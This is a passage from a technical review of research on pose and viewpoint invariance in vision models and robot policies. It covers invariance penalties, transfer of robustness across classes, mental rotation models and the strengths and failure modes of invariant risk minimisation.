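½(‖D₀ − u‖² + ‖D₁ − u‖²) + λ‖D₀ − D₁‖² = ‖m − u‖² + (1 + 4λ)‖d‖².

An error in the average of the two predictions adds as much to the loss as a disagreement of the same size when λ = 0, but only a ninth as much when λ = 2. If both predictions are correct, the loss is zero for any λ, so the λ term can't improve a policy that already fits every training pair perfectly. It could still lead training towards a policy that works better at camera positions absent from the training data.

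The policies trained with the camera up to 62 degrees to either side of its normal position, excluding angles between 20 and 30 degrees. Huang and colleagues tested them at those excluded angles and at 62 to 75 degrees, and ran similar tests for other camera changes. The table gives the success rates from their first training run.

| Camera change | Test positions | Control | With the invariance term |
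|---|---|---|---|
| Moved sideways round the scene | Within the training range | 84.0% | 88.5% |
| Moved sideways round the scene | Inside the gap | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| Moved sideways round the scene | Beyond the training range | 63.8% | 76.0% |
| Moved closer or further away | Inside the gap | 88.7% | 89.6% |
| Moved closer or further away | Beyond the training range | 67.0% | 71.2% |
| Raised | Beyond the training range | 54.9% | 63.7% |
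| Turned on the spot | Beyond the training range | 88.6% | 88.0% |

The gain of 12.2 points beyond the sideways range has a 95% confidence interval of 7.4 to 17.0. In a second training run, the gain was 15.5 points. Inside the gap, the term lowered success by 1.2 points in the first run, which could be due to chance, and by 4.3 points in the second.

This is the strongest evidence here that an invariance term can itself improve performance under a shift, because both policies were trained on the same images. Huang and colleagues also report that, in related work on another type of policy, the benefit disappeared when the paired images no longer showed the same moment. This makes it less likely that the penalty helped through a general stabilising effect.

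The effect varied widely between tasks. With the camera beyond the sideways range, success rose by 40.8 points on tasks that depend on spatial layout and fell by 11.6 on tasks centred on handling particular objects. With the camera moved far to the side and raised, success on the object tasks fell by 40.4 points in the first run. Huang and colleagues suggest that agreement between views helps the arm go to the right place but doesn't help it grasp precisely.

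Varied training images also mattered more than the invariance term. Before training on the pairs, the policy succeeded on 21.4% of tasks with the camera moved round or above the scene. The control, which trained on varied views without the term, succeeded on between 55% and 86% when the camera moved sideways or upwards. *InfiNoVA* (Gottam, Rueckert and Dave, 2026) likewise added rendered views without an invariance term, and its policy succeeded 5.4 times as often on unseen viewpoints as an unaugmented one.

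The penalty can also damage outputs that should change with the viewpoint. Huang and colleagues' model predicts both the robot's movements and the next camera image, which should depend on the viewpoint. If the loss also penalises differences between the images predicted from two views, its optimal solution shrinks the difference between them to 1/(1 + 4λ) of its true size, or one-ninth (0.111) for λ = 2. A small test network came close, at 0.116. In the full model, the predicted images became blurred averages of the two views. Huang and colleagues therefore applied the penalty only to outputs that should not change with the camera.

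Jeong, Chun and Kim (2026), in *Learning to Act Robustly with View-Invariant Latent Actions*, also found that selective invariance helped. They trained a network to represent movements the same way from every viewpoint, without requiring this of the whole scene. On a block-lifting task, the resulting policy succeeded in 94.7% of attempts from unseen viewpoints, compared with 77.0% for a policy that started from an ordinary ImageNet network. CLASS and ReViWo, which train a representation of the whole scene to be stable across views, scored 65.0% and 38.0%.

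On the same task, CLASS scored 51.3% and the ImageNet network 28.1% when the camera was outside the whole range of training angles. The methods also differed in other aspects of training, so these gaps don't measure the effect of invariance alone.

All these results come from models that predict robot movements, not image labels. A robot makes a long series of decisions, so small errors caused by a new viewpoint can add up, while a classifier is still correct after its output changes if the right class still has the highest score. An invariance term might therefore help classifiers less than it helps robots.

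### Robustness from a wrist camera

A policy can also appear robust to viewpoint changes without being invariant to them. Many robots have one camera that watches the scene and another on the wrist, and viewpoint tests usually move only the scene camera. These tests hardly affect the wrist camera's view, so the policy can rely on it.

Huang and colleagues tested how much this matters by blacking out each camera in a published policy. With both cameras working, the policy completed 80.5% of tasks in which the scene camera had moved. This fell to 66.6% with the scene camera blacked out and to 0.2% with the wrist camera blacked out. The policy could therefore complete most of these tasks without the image that the test had altered. The 0.2% is harder to interpret, because a black image may disrupt the policy's behaviour as well as remove information.

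When the scene camera moved, the policy with a wrist camera lost 19.0 points, while a comparable policy without one lost 67.2. Huang and colleagues therefore removed the wrist camera from their own experiments. An image classifier would have a similar problem if it could guess the label from something in the photograph that stayed the same when the object turned, such as a distinctive background. It would score well on new poses without having learned to recognise the object in them.

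### Pose information in vision-language models

If accuracy under shift required removing pose information from the representation, strong models should have removed most of it. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tested this with photographs of 73 products on a turntable. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal features, compared two views of the same object and were tested on objects absent from their training data. The table gives the range of scores across three vision-language models, adjusted so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

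| Question | Features of the two images | State just before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has the object turned? | 98.0–98.6 | 100 |
| Is the turn small, medium or large? | 28.0–30.2 | 15.4–31.5 |
| What is the exact angle? | 15.0–20.1 | 13.0–15.7 |

The models therefore retain information about pose, though a linear probe can recover only part of it. A probe could answer the first question by detecting any difference between the two images, so the scores on the size of the turn are better evidence. Those scores fell below zero when labels were assigned at random, so the probes are unlikely to have found a pattern by chance.

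The models did not fully use the pose information in their features. Using the same internal state, the probes scored 17 to 19 points higher than the models' own answers on the size of the rotation. Giving the models a text description of the rotation, decoded from their own features, raised average accuracy on the paper's eight rotation tasks by 7.9 to 12.6 points. This would have been impossible if the features had contained no pose information.

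Researchers can't probe larger commercial models this way, but the models' answers provide some evidence. GPT-5.4 correctly identified whether an object had turned in 97.9% of cases and the size of the turn in 53.1%, where guessing would give about 33%. It must therefore retain at least some information about pose.

These tests didn't measure object recognition, so they can't show whether the remaining pose information causes recognition errors. They show that capable models can lack invariant representations, though their object predictions may still be invariant.

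### An experiment that would isolate the cause

A decisive experiment would apply Huang and colleagues' design to object recognition. Researchers would photograph many objects from each class on a turntable, under fixed lighting and against a plain background. They would train classifiers on views up to 60 degrees from the front, except those between 20 and 30 degrees, and test them on new objects viewed from 20 to 30 degrees and from beyond 60 degrees. Every class would appear equally often in every training pose, so that pose did not help predict the label.

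All the classifiers would see the same images in the same order, start from the same weights and train for the same number of steps. They would differ only in the penalty:

| Version | Images compared | What the penalty makes similar |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Same object, different poses | Nothing (weight of zero) |
| Invariant predictions | Same object, different poses | Class probabilities |
| Class grouping | Different objects of one class, same pose | Class probabilities |
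| Invariant representation | Same object, different poses | Internal features |

To keep the images identical, every version would process both kinds of pair, even if its penalty used only one of them.

If invariance to pose raises accuracy, the version with invariant predictions should beat both the control and the class-grouping version on unseen poses. If class grouping does just as well, the benefit comes from making members of a class look alike to the classifier, which is the alternative explanation for Sakai and colleagues' result. Comparing the last version with the second would show whether removing pose information from the features helps more than invariant predictions alone.

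Researchers should also increase the penalty in several steps and check that accuracy rises with invariance. They would need to measure the two on different images, because accurate predictions automatically agree with each other. For example, they could measure invariance on new objects in the training poses, and accuracy on the unseen poses. They should leave confidence out of the invariance measure and choose the penalty's strength using poses that aren't in the final test.

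Each version would need several training runs, since the result inside Huang and colleagues' gap varied by three points between runs. Repeating the experiment with more training poses would show whether the penalty still helps once the data are varied. The same design would work for lighting, using pairs of photographs that differ only in lamp position.

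## Does robustness to pose carry over to objects seen in few poses?

Experiments have found that robustness to pose carries over only partly to objects seen in few poses. A network that had learned to ignore pose as a general rule could apply it to any object, so training on cars from every side would help it recognise buses from the front, even if all its training buses faced sideways. In practice, transfer works best when a familiar view is rotated within the image plane, and mostly fails when the new view shows a different side of the object. Some of the failures may also have occurred because pose was a clue to the label in training. This was a problem in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment with 27 varied classes and in several of the studies below.

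### A grid of classes and viewpoints

Madan and colleagues arranged their images in a square grid, with a row for each class and a column for each viewpoint. Their Biased-Cars dataset contains rendered street scenes with five car models, seen from five 18° ranges of viewpoint that together run from the front of the car to its side. The images of toy vehicles form a six-by-six grid.

The researchers set aside one cell from each row and each column as the test set. They then picked training combinations from the remaining cells, taking the same number from every row and column. They kept the total number of training images fixed, at 3,400 for Biased-Cars and 70,000 for the toys. Each car combination therefore had 680 images with one viewpoint per model and 170 with four.

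The networks started from random weights and learned to predict class and viewpoint. The "shared" design used the same layers for both tasks except the last ones, while the "separate" design used a different network for each task.

Madan and colleagues scored the networks by the geometric mean of their accuracies on class and viewpoint, so 90% on one and 40% on the other would count as 60%. This score rose substantially on the held-out combinations as the number of training combinations grew, in both designs and on all the datasets. It fell slightly on familiar combinations, because the networks had fewer images of each. They plot the results without listing the values, but the gaps of 40 to almost 80 points in similar experiments by Sakai and colleagues give an idea of the scale.

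With more combinations, some training viewpoints are also closer to the held-out ones, which could explain the improvement. To check this, Madan and colleagues started with the viewpoints nearest to the held-out ones and added increasingly distant ones, and the score still rose.

Separate networks for class and viewpoint did much better than shared ones on held-out combinations, although shared networks were equal or slightly better on familiar ones. Network size doesn't explain the difference, since separate networks beat shared ones with eight times as many neurons. Madan and colleagues attribute it to the fact that a network with a single task doesn't have to preserve information about the other. This gives some support for removing nuisance information, because the shared layers had to retain viewpoint and the separate class network did not.

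### Viewpoint as a clue to the class

Adding combinations shows the network each class from more sides, but it also makes viewpoint less predictive of class. In the five-by-five grid, if each car model appears from only one viewpoint, each viewpoint also shows only one model, so the viewpoint alone identifies the model every time. With two viewpoints per model, a guess based on viewpoint alone is right 50% of the time, with three 33%, and with four 25%. Four is the maximum because the test set uses the fifth.

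A network that predicted the model from the viewpoint would get every held-out image wrong, because each one shows a model from a viewpoint never paired with it in training. Training on more combinations of model and viewpoint makes this shortcut less useful. The improvement could therefore come from better coverage of each class, a weaker spurious correlation, or both.

When each model is seen from k viewpoints, knowing the viewpoint gives log₂(5/k) bits of information about the model. This falls from 2.3 bits with one viewpoint per model to 0.3 bits with four. Even with four, each viewpoint rules out one model, and that model is always the right answer on the held-out images.

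The test with increasingly distant viewpoints doesn't rule out this explanation, because the correlation weakens there too. The explanation could also account for the advantage of separate networks. A shared network is trained to detect viewpoint, so its class layer can easily use viewpoint as a shortcut.

Researchers could separate the two effects by keeping four viewpoints per model and changing how often each one occurs. Each model could have a different main viewpoint that supplies 85% of its images, with 5% coming from each of the other three. A classifier could then identify the model from viewpoint alone 85% of the time, instead of 25%. Coverage would be the same as in the even version, so any difference on the held-out combinations would come from the frequencies.

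### Selective and invariant neurons

Madan and colleagues also looked for individual neurons that respond to one class from every viewpoint. For each neuron, they averaged its activity over the images in each cell of the grid and rescaled the averages to lie between 0 and 1. The neuron's preferred class is the one with the highest average activity. If â is that average and ā is the average for all the other classes, the neuron's selectivity is

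S = (â − ā) / (â + ā).

Its invariance depends on how much its activity for the preferred class varies between viewpoints:

I = 1 − (highest activity − lowest activity).

The specialisation score, Γ = √(S × I), is high only if both S and I are high. Suppose a neuron's activity for a Ford Thunderbird is 1.0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 across the five viewpoints, and averages 0.2 for other cars. Then S is 0.6, I is 0.7 and Γ is about 0.65. For neurons that respond mainly to viewpoint, the score is calculated with class and viewpoint swapped.

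The median specialisation score rose with the number of training combinations and was higher in separate networks, matching the pattern in accuracy. Madan (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, presents this as a causal chain in which diverse data produce invariant representations, which improve generalisation. The scores alone can't establish that, because they are calculated using the neurons' activity on the held-out combinations. Recognising a Thunderbird in the held-out view will therefore tend to raise a network's score. A weaker correlation between viewpoint and class could also raise both accuracy and specialisation.

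These experiments use the same number of viewpoints for every class, so they show the effect of adding viewpoints to all classes, but not whether adding them to some classes helps the others.

### Rare classes in unbalanced data

In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* (2022), Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues tested this on Kuzushiji-49, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes. They removed images until a few classes dominated. The largest class had 4,828 of the 7,864 training images, and the smallest had five. They repeated this 30 times, randomly choosing each time which characters were common and which were rare, so the results don't depend on one particular choice.

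They made three versions of the data. In the first, they rotated each image by a random angle. In the second, they changed the brightness of the background, and in the third, they made the strokes thicker or thinner. Each training image received one random change, chosen from the same distribution for every class. This largely avoids the problem in the grid experiments, because a character's angle is unrelated to its class, apart from chance patterns in the smallest classes.

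Zhou and colleagues measured invariance by the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between a network's class probabilities for an image x and for a transformed copy x′:

eKLD = E[ KL( p(y | x) ‖ p(y | x′) ) ].

A network gets a perfect score of zero if the transformation doesn't change its predicted probabilities. The divergence is 0.23 if its probabilities for two classes change from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, and 1.76 if they change to 10% and 90%. Unlike Deng and colleagues' effective invariance, this measure gives a perfect score to low-confidence predictions that don't change.

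For all three transformations, the networks were much less invariant on small classes than on large ones. This is good evidence that they had not learned a general rule for ignoring them. A network that had learned to ignore rotation, for example, would give the same answer for a rare character before and after it was rotated, even if that answer was wrong.

Resampling, a common remedy for unbalanced data, shows the network images from small classes more often, but repeating the same five characters doesn't add any new angles. When Zhou and colleagues applied it in the later part of training, the networks became more invariant overall, but a large gap between small and large classes remained.

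Large classes had more original characters as well as more angles, so either could have caused the difference. To separate the two, the researchers built another version of the dataset in which every class had just five original images and larger classes had more transformed copies of those five. The pattern was the same, so most of the invariance to a transformation came from seeing many examples of it within the class.

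### Generating the missing variation

Zhou and colleagues then tried to transfer the variation explicitly. Their method, Generative Invariance Transfer (GIT), trains an image generator on the whole dataset without class labels. Given an image, the generator produces versions of it that vary in ways common across the dataset, such as background or stroke thickness. Because the generator doesn't depend on class, it can apply changes learned from common characters to rare ones. The classifier then trains on these versions, each with the label of its original image.

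The generated images are imperfect and can make the classifier worse on large classes, which already have plenty of real variation. In most experiments, Zhou and colleagues therefore generated copies only for classes below a certain size. The table gives accuracy averaged equally over classes, with and without GIT. LDAM is a training loss designed for unbalanced data.

| Dataset | Resampling | Resampling with GIT | LDAM and resampling | LDAM and resampling with GIT |
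|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, varied background | 42.2% | 50.0% | 54.1% | 58.9% |
| Characters, varied strokes | 39.5% | 49.2% | 50.4% | 56.8% |
| Traffic signs | 64.5% | 75.2% | 77.3% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.3% | 77.3% | 76.7% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.0% | 42.7% | 43.2% | 44.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 17.0% | 17.4% | 20.5% | 22.0% |

GIT improved accuracy in every case, by between half a point and almost 11 points. The largest gain, on traffic signs, somewhat overstates the benefit, because ordinary training without resampling scored 68.9% there. That gain also depended on the size limit, since resampling with GIT scored only 66.2% when the researchers generated copies for all the traffic-sign classes.

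On the characters with varied backgrounds, GIT did better than training on copies with the true background changes, which scored 44.2% with resampling alone. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the generator also learned natural variation in the handwriting. If so, the gain doesn't measure only the effect of invariance to background.

GIT brought no improvement on iNaturalist, which has 8,142 species, perhaps because the generator couldn't vary the pictures without altering the species. On CIFAR-10 with resampling, RandAugment, a standard set of random alterations, scored 78.8%, slightly more than GIT's 77.3%. Zhou and colleagues did not try GIT on rotation, because they knew of no generator of this type that had learned it, so GIT has not yet been shown to transfer robustness to pose.

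### Which new orientations networks can handle

Cooper and Harari tested transfer between objects directly, using rendered 3D models. In each experiment, a network learned to tell 50 individual objects apart, such as 50 aeroplanes. It saw between 10 and 40 of them in every orientation. The others could rotate fully around one axis, but in most experiments they rotated no more than about 6° either way around a second axis and 14° around the third. Every object had 4,000 training images, so increasing the number of objects seen in every orientation did not add data.

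Seeing more objects in full helped mainly with flat rotations of the familiar views. To predict which orientations would work, the researchers scored each one by its relation to the nearest familiar orientation in three ways:

- The first score is high when only a small turn separates the two. For a turn of φ degrees, it is 1 − φ/180, so a 45° turn scores 0.75.
- The second is high when the turn is close to a flat rotation of the picture. It is 1 if the object turns about the line from the camera to the object, and 0 if it turns about an axis at right angles to that line.
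- The third applies the first two scores to views with a matching outline, such as an aeroplane from the front and from behind.

The sum of curves fitted to each score predicted the pattern of accuracy well, with a correlation above 0.8 in every condition. Accuracy stayed at or below chance in orientations that the formula classed as unpredictable from the familiar ones.

Training on ImageNet first made no meaningful difference. Adding random flat rotations to all the training images gave high accuracy on flat rotations of the familiar views, but these were the orientations where there was already some transfer.

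Robustness to pose also transferred somewhat between different kinds of object. Networks that saw aeroplanes from all sides became better at recognising shapes made of cubes, which they had seen in only some poses, and vice versa. This would be unexpected if networks learned about each object in isolation.

The failures may again be partly due to a correlation. In training, only the fully seen objects appeared in the orientations missing for the partly seen ones. A network could learn to rule out the partly seen objects whenever it saw one of those orientations, which would push its accuracy on them below chance. But the same correlation was present for flat rotations, where the networks did much better, so it can't be the whole explanation. Cooper and Harari suggest that the networks also fail because turning an object in depth hides some of its parts behind others.

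They also measured whether neurons responded equally to an object in familiar and new orientations. Accuracy on the partly seen objects was higher when neurons were more invariant to those objects' orientation. Neurons that were invariant for fully seen objects also tended to be invariant for partly seen ones. They infer that invariance spreads through shared features. For example, a neuron that learns to detect one aeroplane's tail at many angles may also detect another aeroplane's tail at those angles.

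The results for the fully seen objects complicate this account, because the networks recognised these objects almost perfectly in every orientation, including those in which the neurons were not very invariant. Invariant neurons may help a network recognise objects from views that were missing in training, but they don't seem necessary for views that were included.

### A theory of when symmetries transfer

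*On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (Perin and Deny, 2024) offers a mathematical explanation for the weak transfer. Perin and Deny first rotated handwritten digits to eight equally spaced angles and left the upright images of one digit, such as 5, out of training. Three types of network learned the other images well but did much worse on the omitted ones. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help, but using more closely spaced angles did.

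Their theory relies on the fact that an extremely wide network behaves like kernel regression. A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two images are, and kernel regression predicts a new image's label from the labels of similar training images. The network's architecture determines the kernel.

Suppose there are two digits, labelled +1 and −1, and a set of rotated images of each. Let K be the table of similarities between all the images and y the list of labels. If we leave out image i and predict its label from the rest, a standard formula gives the error as

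(K⁻¹y)ᵢ / (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ.

Perin and Deny arrange the images so that the two digits alternate, and assume that the similarity of two images depends only on how far apart they are in this circular order. A Fourier transform then splits K into patterns of different frequency, each with a strength λ, called an eigenvalue. The alternating labels +1, −1, +1, −1 are exactly the pattern with the highest frequency, so K⁻¹y is y divided by that pattern's eigenvalue, λ_N. The diagonal entries of K⁻¹ all equal the average of 1/λ. The error is therefore

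ε = (1/λ_N) / (average of 1/λ over all frequencies).

An error below 1 leaves the prediction on the correct side of zero.

The smallest case has two digits in two orientations each. Let b be the similarity between the two orientations of one digit, and a the similarity between any image of one digit and any image of the other. Each image has a similarity of 1 to itself. The eigenvalues are 1 + 2a + b, 1 − b (twice) and 1 − 2a + b, and the last of these is λ_N.

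| Similarity within a digit (b) | Similarity between digits (a) | Error | Prediction (correct: +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.51 | −1.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.67 | +0.33 |

In both rows, the training data include the other digit in both orientations, but the model doesn't learn from this that rotation is irrelevant. It classifies the missing image correctly only when that image is similar enough to the remaining image of the same digit.

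Perin and Deny find that transfer succeeds when the classes are far apart and the training angles are close together. Accuracy improves gradually as the angles get closer, and the networks never suddenly learn the symmetry. They conclude that standard networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that isn't built into their architecture.

The assumption about similarities doesn't hold exactly for real digits, so the entries of K are averaged to make it hold. The simplified formula still tracked the exact kernel errors well for most architectures. It also roughly matched the accuracy of an ordinary trained network on ten digits with 13 original images each.

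Architecture can guarantee transfer for some changes. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the image. If its last step averages each filter's output over all positions (global average pooling), shifting the object, with wrap-around at the edges, does not change the averages, so two shifted copies have a similarity of 1. In the small example, b = 1 makes the eigenvalue 1 − b zero, so the average of 1/λ becomes infinite and the error falls to zero.

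Without this averaging, even a convolutional network fails to transfer shifts from one class to another. Madan and colleagues found the same in practice when they removed the pooling step from a network trained on digits in different positions. Its accuracy on digits in held-out positions dropped to the baseline.

Pooling doesn't guarantee invariance to rotation, but the pooled networks still made surprisingly small errors on rotated digits. Perin and Deny can't fully explain this, but suggest that rotated copies of an image share local details. This could also help explain why Cooper and Harari's networks, most of which used the pooled ResNet-18, handled flat rotations better than other rotations.

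The claim that standard networks have no mechanism for learning symmetries is stronger than the evidence. The theory assumes that the kernel, which measures similarity between images, stays fixed during training. In a real network, the features change during training, and so do the similarities. The theory also doesn't obviously predict that Cooper and Harari's networks would do better on partly seen objects when more of the other objects were fully seen. Its tests used small digits and in-plane rotations, with no prior training on large image collections.

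### Building new combinations by addition

The additive representations that Uselis and colleagues found in networks trained on varied combinations would allow much better transfer. With them, a network can in effect work out a missing combination from three others:

r(bus, front) = r(bus, side) + r(car, front) − r(car, side).

Turning an object from side to front adds the difference between the two car views, whatever the object's class. The character networks lacked this kind of general rule.

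In a grid of five classes by five viewpoints, nine well-chosen cells are then enough to determine the representations of all 25. If each class is seen from only one viewpoint, and that viewpoint is different for every class, the five cells have nothing in common that would link the pose parts. Two viewpoints per class can be enough if each class shares a viewpoint with the next, so that the cells connect all five classes and all five viewpoints.

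This calculation assumes the additive structure, but a network has to learn it, and Uselis and colleagues infer that even DINO and CLIP have it only partly. A network trained on a sparse grid may therefore fail even when the grid in principle contains all the information the network needs.

The additive formula is also a strong assumption for objects that turn in depth. Turning a bus reveals a windscreen and turning an aeroplane reveals a nose, so their appearance changes differently. For the formula to hold, a network would need features abstract enough to represent "front" in the same way for both.

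### Keeping pose and undoing the rotation

A system can represent pose explicitly and turn the object back to a familiar orientation, instead of learning to ignore pose. The representation is then equivariant, meaning it changes in step with the object. For a rotation T, an invariant representation r satisfies r(Tx) = r(x), while an equivariant one satisfies r(Tx) = T r(x). The final answer can still be invariant, because the system aligns objects before comparing them. Singhal and colleagues' alignment procedure does something similar for flat pictures.

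People seem to do this when they compare unfamiliar shapes. In experiments by Shepard and Metzler in the 1970s, participants judged whether two shapes made of cubes were the same or mirror images. Their response time rose by about one second for every 60° of rotation between the shapes. Rotations in depth took them no longer than flat rotations, whereas flat rotations were much easier for the networks of Cooper and Harari.

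Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments*, built a neural model of mental rotation. They first had 19 people do the task in virtual reality, and excluded four for atypical behaviour. In one version, participants could turn one of the shapes with a thumbstick, but the shape disappeared while it moved. Participants made 1.05 turns on average and usually stopped once the shapes were within about 45° of each other, so rough alignment was evidently enough for them to decide.

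The model works in three steps:

1. An encoder converts a single picture into a three-dimensional grid of numbers that the model can rotate. It learns from 50,000 pairs of views. Training rotates the grid from each view into the pose of the other and checks whether it reproduces the other picture.
2. A second network translates the grid into a list of directions, such as "up" or "left", that traces the path from cube to cube. The list stays the same within a quarter-turn of viewing angles and changes beyond it.
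3. A third network compares the lists for the two shapes. It either gives an answer or chooses a rotation, which the model applies to the grid before comparing again.

Khazoum and colleagues report that the model closely reproduces people's accuracy, response times and choice of rotations, but only with all three of its parts. A repeated process like this also fits Ollikka and colleagues' finding that people needed more viewing time to recognise objects in unusual poses.

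A classifier built this way could store a bus in one orientation and rotate each new image to match it. In principle, it would not need to learn separately for each class that pose is irrelevant, because the same rotation works on any object the encoder can represent. But Khazoum and colleagues tested their model only on comparing pairs of cube shapes, not on naming objects, and with an encoder trained on many views of such shapes. An encoder that had seen buses only from the side would have to infer what the front looks like before the model could rotate one, and it could learn to do that only from other vehicles.

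## Do methods that enforce invariance beat ordinary training?

In a comparison of 45,900 networks, those trained with invariance penalties were about as accurate in new environments as those trained normally. Penalties have clearly beaten ordinary training on data where a correlation between nuisance and label reverses at test time. The best-known penalty, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), has had both results. Developers using IRM only need to know which environment each training image came from, whereas NuRD requires the nuisance itself to be recorded.

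### One last layer for every environment

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) starts from the idea that a spurious correlation is usually stronger in some environments than in others. Suppose the car-and-bus photographs come from two cities. Pose indicates the right class for 80% of the images in one city and 90% in the other, while shape does so for 80% in both. If a developer pools the images, pose is right 85% of the time and looks like the better cue, but comparing the cities shows that its reliability changes.

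IRM looks for a representation r for which a single last layer w is the best possible one in every environment:

minimise Σ R_e(w ∘ r) over r and w, where w must also minimise R_e(w′ ∘ r) over all last layers w′ in each environment e.

R_e is the average loss in environment e. The problem has two levels because checking whether a representation is allowed requires solving a separate minimisation for each environment.

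For the usual losses, the constraint means that the average label for a given value of the representation r(x) must be the same in every environment. If r contains only pose, the best last layer gives a front view an 80% chance of being a car in the first city and 90% in the second, so no single last layer is best in both. A representation of both pose and shape also fails, because a front view with a bus-like shape has a 50% chance of being a car in the first city and 69% in the second. A representation of shape alone satisfies the constraint, because a car-like shape means an 80% chance of a car in both cities.

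Solving the nested problem directly is too hard for a deep network. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore treat the network's whole output f(x) as the representation, fix the last layer at the number 1, and minimise

Σ [ R_e(f) + λ (dR_e(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ].

The derivative shows whether multiplying every output by a slightly larger or smaller number would reduce the loss in that environment. If it is zero in every environment, rescaling the outputs would not reduce the loss in any of them. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty.

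They tested this practical version, IRMv1, on separating coloured digits 0–4 from 5–9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape matched the label only 75% of the time. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
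| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) scored almost 50 points higher than ordinary training, without colour being specified as the problem. It came within about 6 points of a network given images without colour.

### How IRM differs from matching representations

Domain-adversarial training and similar methods push representations towards the same distribution in every environment. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) lets the distribution differ between environments as long as the relation between representation and label stays the same.

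Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the difference with three numbers. The input x₁ has variance v, the output y is x₁ plus noise of variance v, and a second input x₂ is y plus noise of variance 1. The best linear prediction from both inputs is

(x₁ + v x₂) / (v + 1).

With v = 10 in one training environment and v = 20 in the other, the best weight on x₂ is 0.91 in the first and 0.95 in the second. When x₁ is used alone, its best weight is 1 in both, so IRM keeps it. A method that matches distributions would discard x₁ because it is more spread out in the second environment. But x₁ causes y, and it still predicts y even if x₂ no longer depends on y.

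The experiment with coloured digits doesn't test this advantage. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that matching representations within each class could have worked equally well there, since the digits and the class proportions were the same in every environment.

IRM also has a weakness when class proportions differ between environments. Suppose shape is right 80% of the time in two cities, but the first has equal numbers of cars and buses and the second has 90% cars. A car-like shape then means an 80% chance of a car in the first city and a 97% chance in the second. Shape therefore violates IRM's condition, even though cars and buses look the same in both cities. Shape would still meet the condition for matching within each class. It would meet both conditions if it identified the class perfectly, as it nearly does in most real photographs.

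### How many environments IRM needs

In the car-and-bus example, two cities were enough to show that pose is an unreliable cue to the class. But with several nuisance factors, a network may find a combination of them whose relationship to the class seems stable across all the training environments.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse data made from two kinds of feature. The relation to the label is fixed for invariant features and varies between environments for environmental features. In the linear case, with d environmental features, IRM needs more than d environments. With d or fewer, if the environments differ in the usual way, IRM's best solution relies on environmental features and has a lower training error than the best invariant predictor.

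Suppose there are two such features, a pose score and a background score, and they are equally noisy. The table gives their averages for buses, and cars have the same averages with the opposite sign.

| Environment | Pose | Background | Pose + 2 × background |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training city | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Second training city | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| New city with the correlations reversed | −1 | −2 | −5 |

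In both training cities, the combined score averages 5 for buses and −5 for cars, so the same last layer is best in each. A classifier could therefore satisfy IRM's constraint using only pose and background, then mistake most buses in the new city for cars. A third training city where both features averaged 2 for buses would rule out this combined score, because its average for buses there would be 6. No other combination of the two features has the same average in all three cities.

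Arjovsky and colleagues had given a different count for linear models, d − r + d/r environments, where d is now the number of inputs and r the number of independent directions the representation keeps. With 100 inputs and 10 directions, that is 100 environments. They call their theorem pessimistic and point out that two environments were often enough in practice. The coloured digits are an easy case, though, because colour is a single environmental feature, so two environments already outnumber the features. Real photographs vary in pose, lighting, background and camera, and most of these would take many numbers to describe.

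For non-linear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that follows the invariant rule near the training data and behaves like an ordinary classifier everywhere else. With 100 environmental features, it can differ from the invariant rule on as few as 4 in a million training images, so its penalty is almost the same as the invariant rule's. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like the ordinary classifier on nearly every image, and if the correlations reverse strongly enough, it gets almost all of them wrong.

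This proves that a bad solution exists, but not that training would find it. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, also point out that the construction depends on training environments that barely overlap, which lets the network memorise them. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ordinary training to do just as well as IRM if the environments cover the whole range of conditions.

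### A penalty that a colour cue can satisfy

Kamath and colleagues found a different failure, which adding training environments doesn't fix. They reduced the coloured digits to two cues, shape and colour, each of which indicates one of two classes. In their example, shape indicates the wrong class 10% of the time in every environment. Colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% at test.

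They compared ordinary training with the ideal form of IRM and with the linear form, which requires only that no rescaling of the outputs can reduce the loss. IRMv1 approximates the linear form. The table gives each classifier's output when shape indicates class +1. The loss is half the squared difference between output and label.

| Method | Colour agrees with shape | Colour disagrees | Loss at test |
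|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Ideal IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Ideal IRM ignores colour, while linear IRM depends on it even more than ordinary training does. When the cues agree, linear IRM's classifier outputs 0.96, slightly above the average label of 0.95 in the first training environment and 0.93 in the second. When they disagree, it outputs 0.29, which is below the averages of 0.38 and 0.50. Raising all the outputs together would increase the first error and reduce the second. These effects cancel exactly in both environments, so linear IRM's constraint allows the classifier. Ideal IRM would correct the two cases separately, so it rejects the classifier.

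Some algebra shows why extra environments can't help. For a fixed classifier f, the derivative in the penalty is

E[f(x)²] − E[f(x) y].

When only the error rate of colour changes, both averages change linearly with it. If their difference is zero at error rates of 20% and 25%, it is zero at every rate, including 90%. The classifier therefore also satisfies the constraint in the test environment, where the relation between colour and label is reversed. Kamath and colleagues report that the problem remains even with infinitely many training environments.

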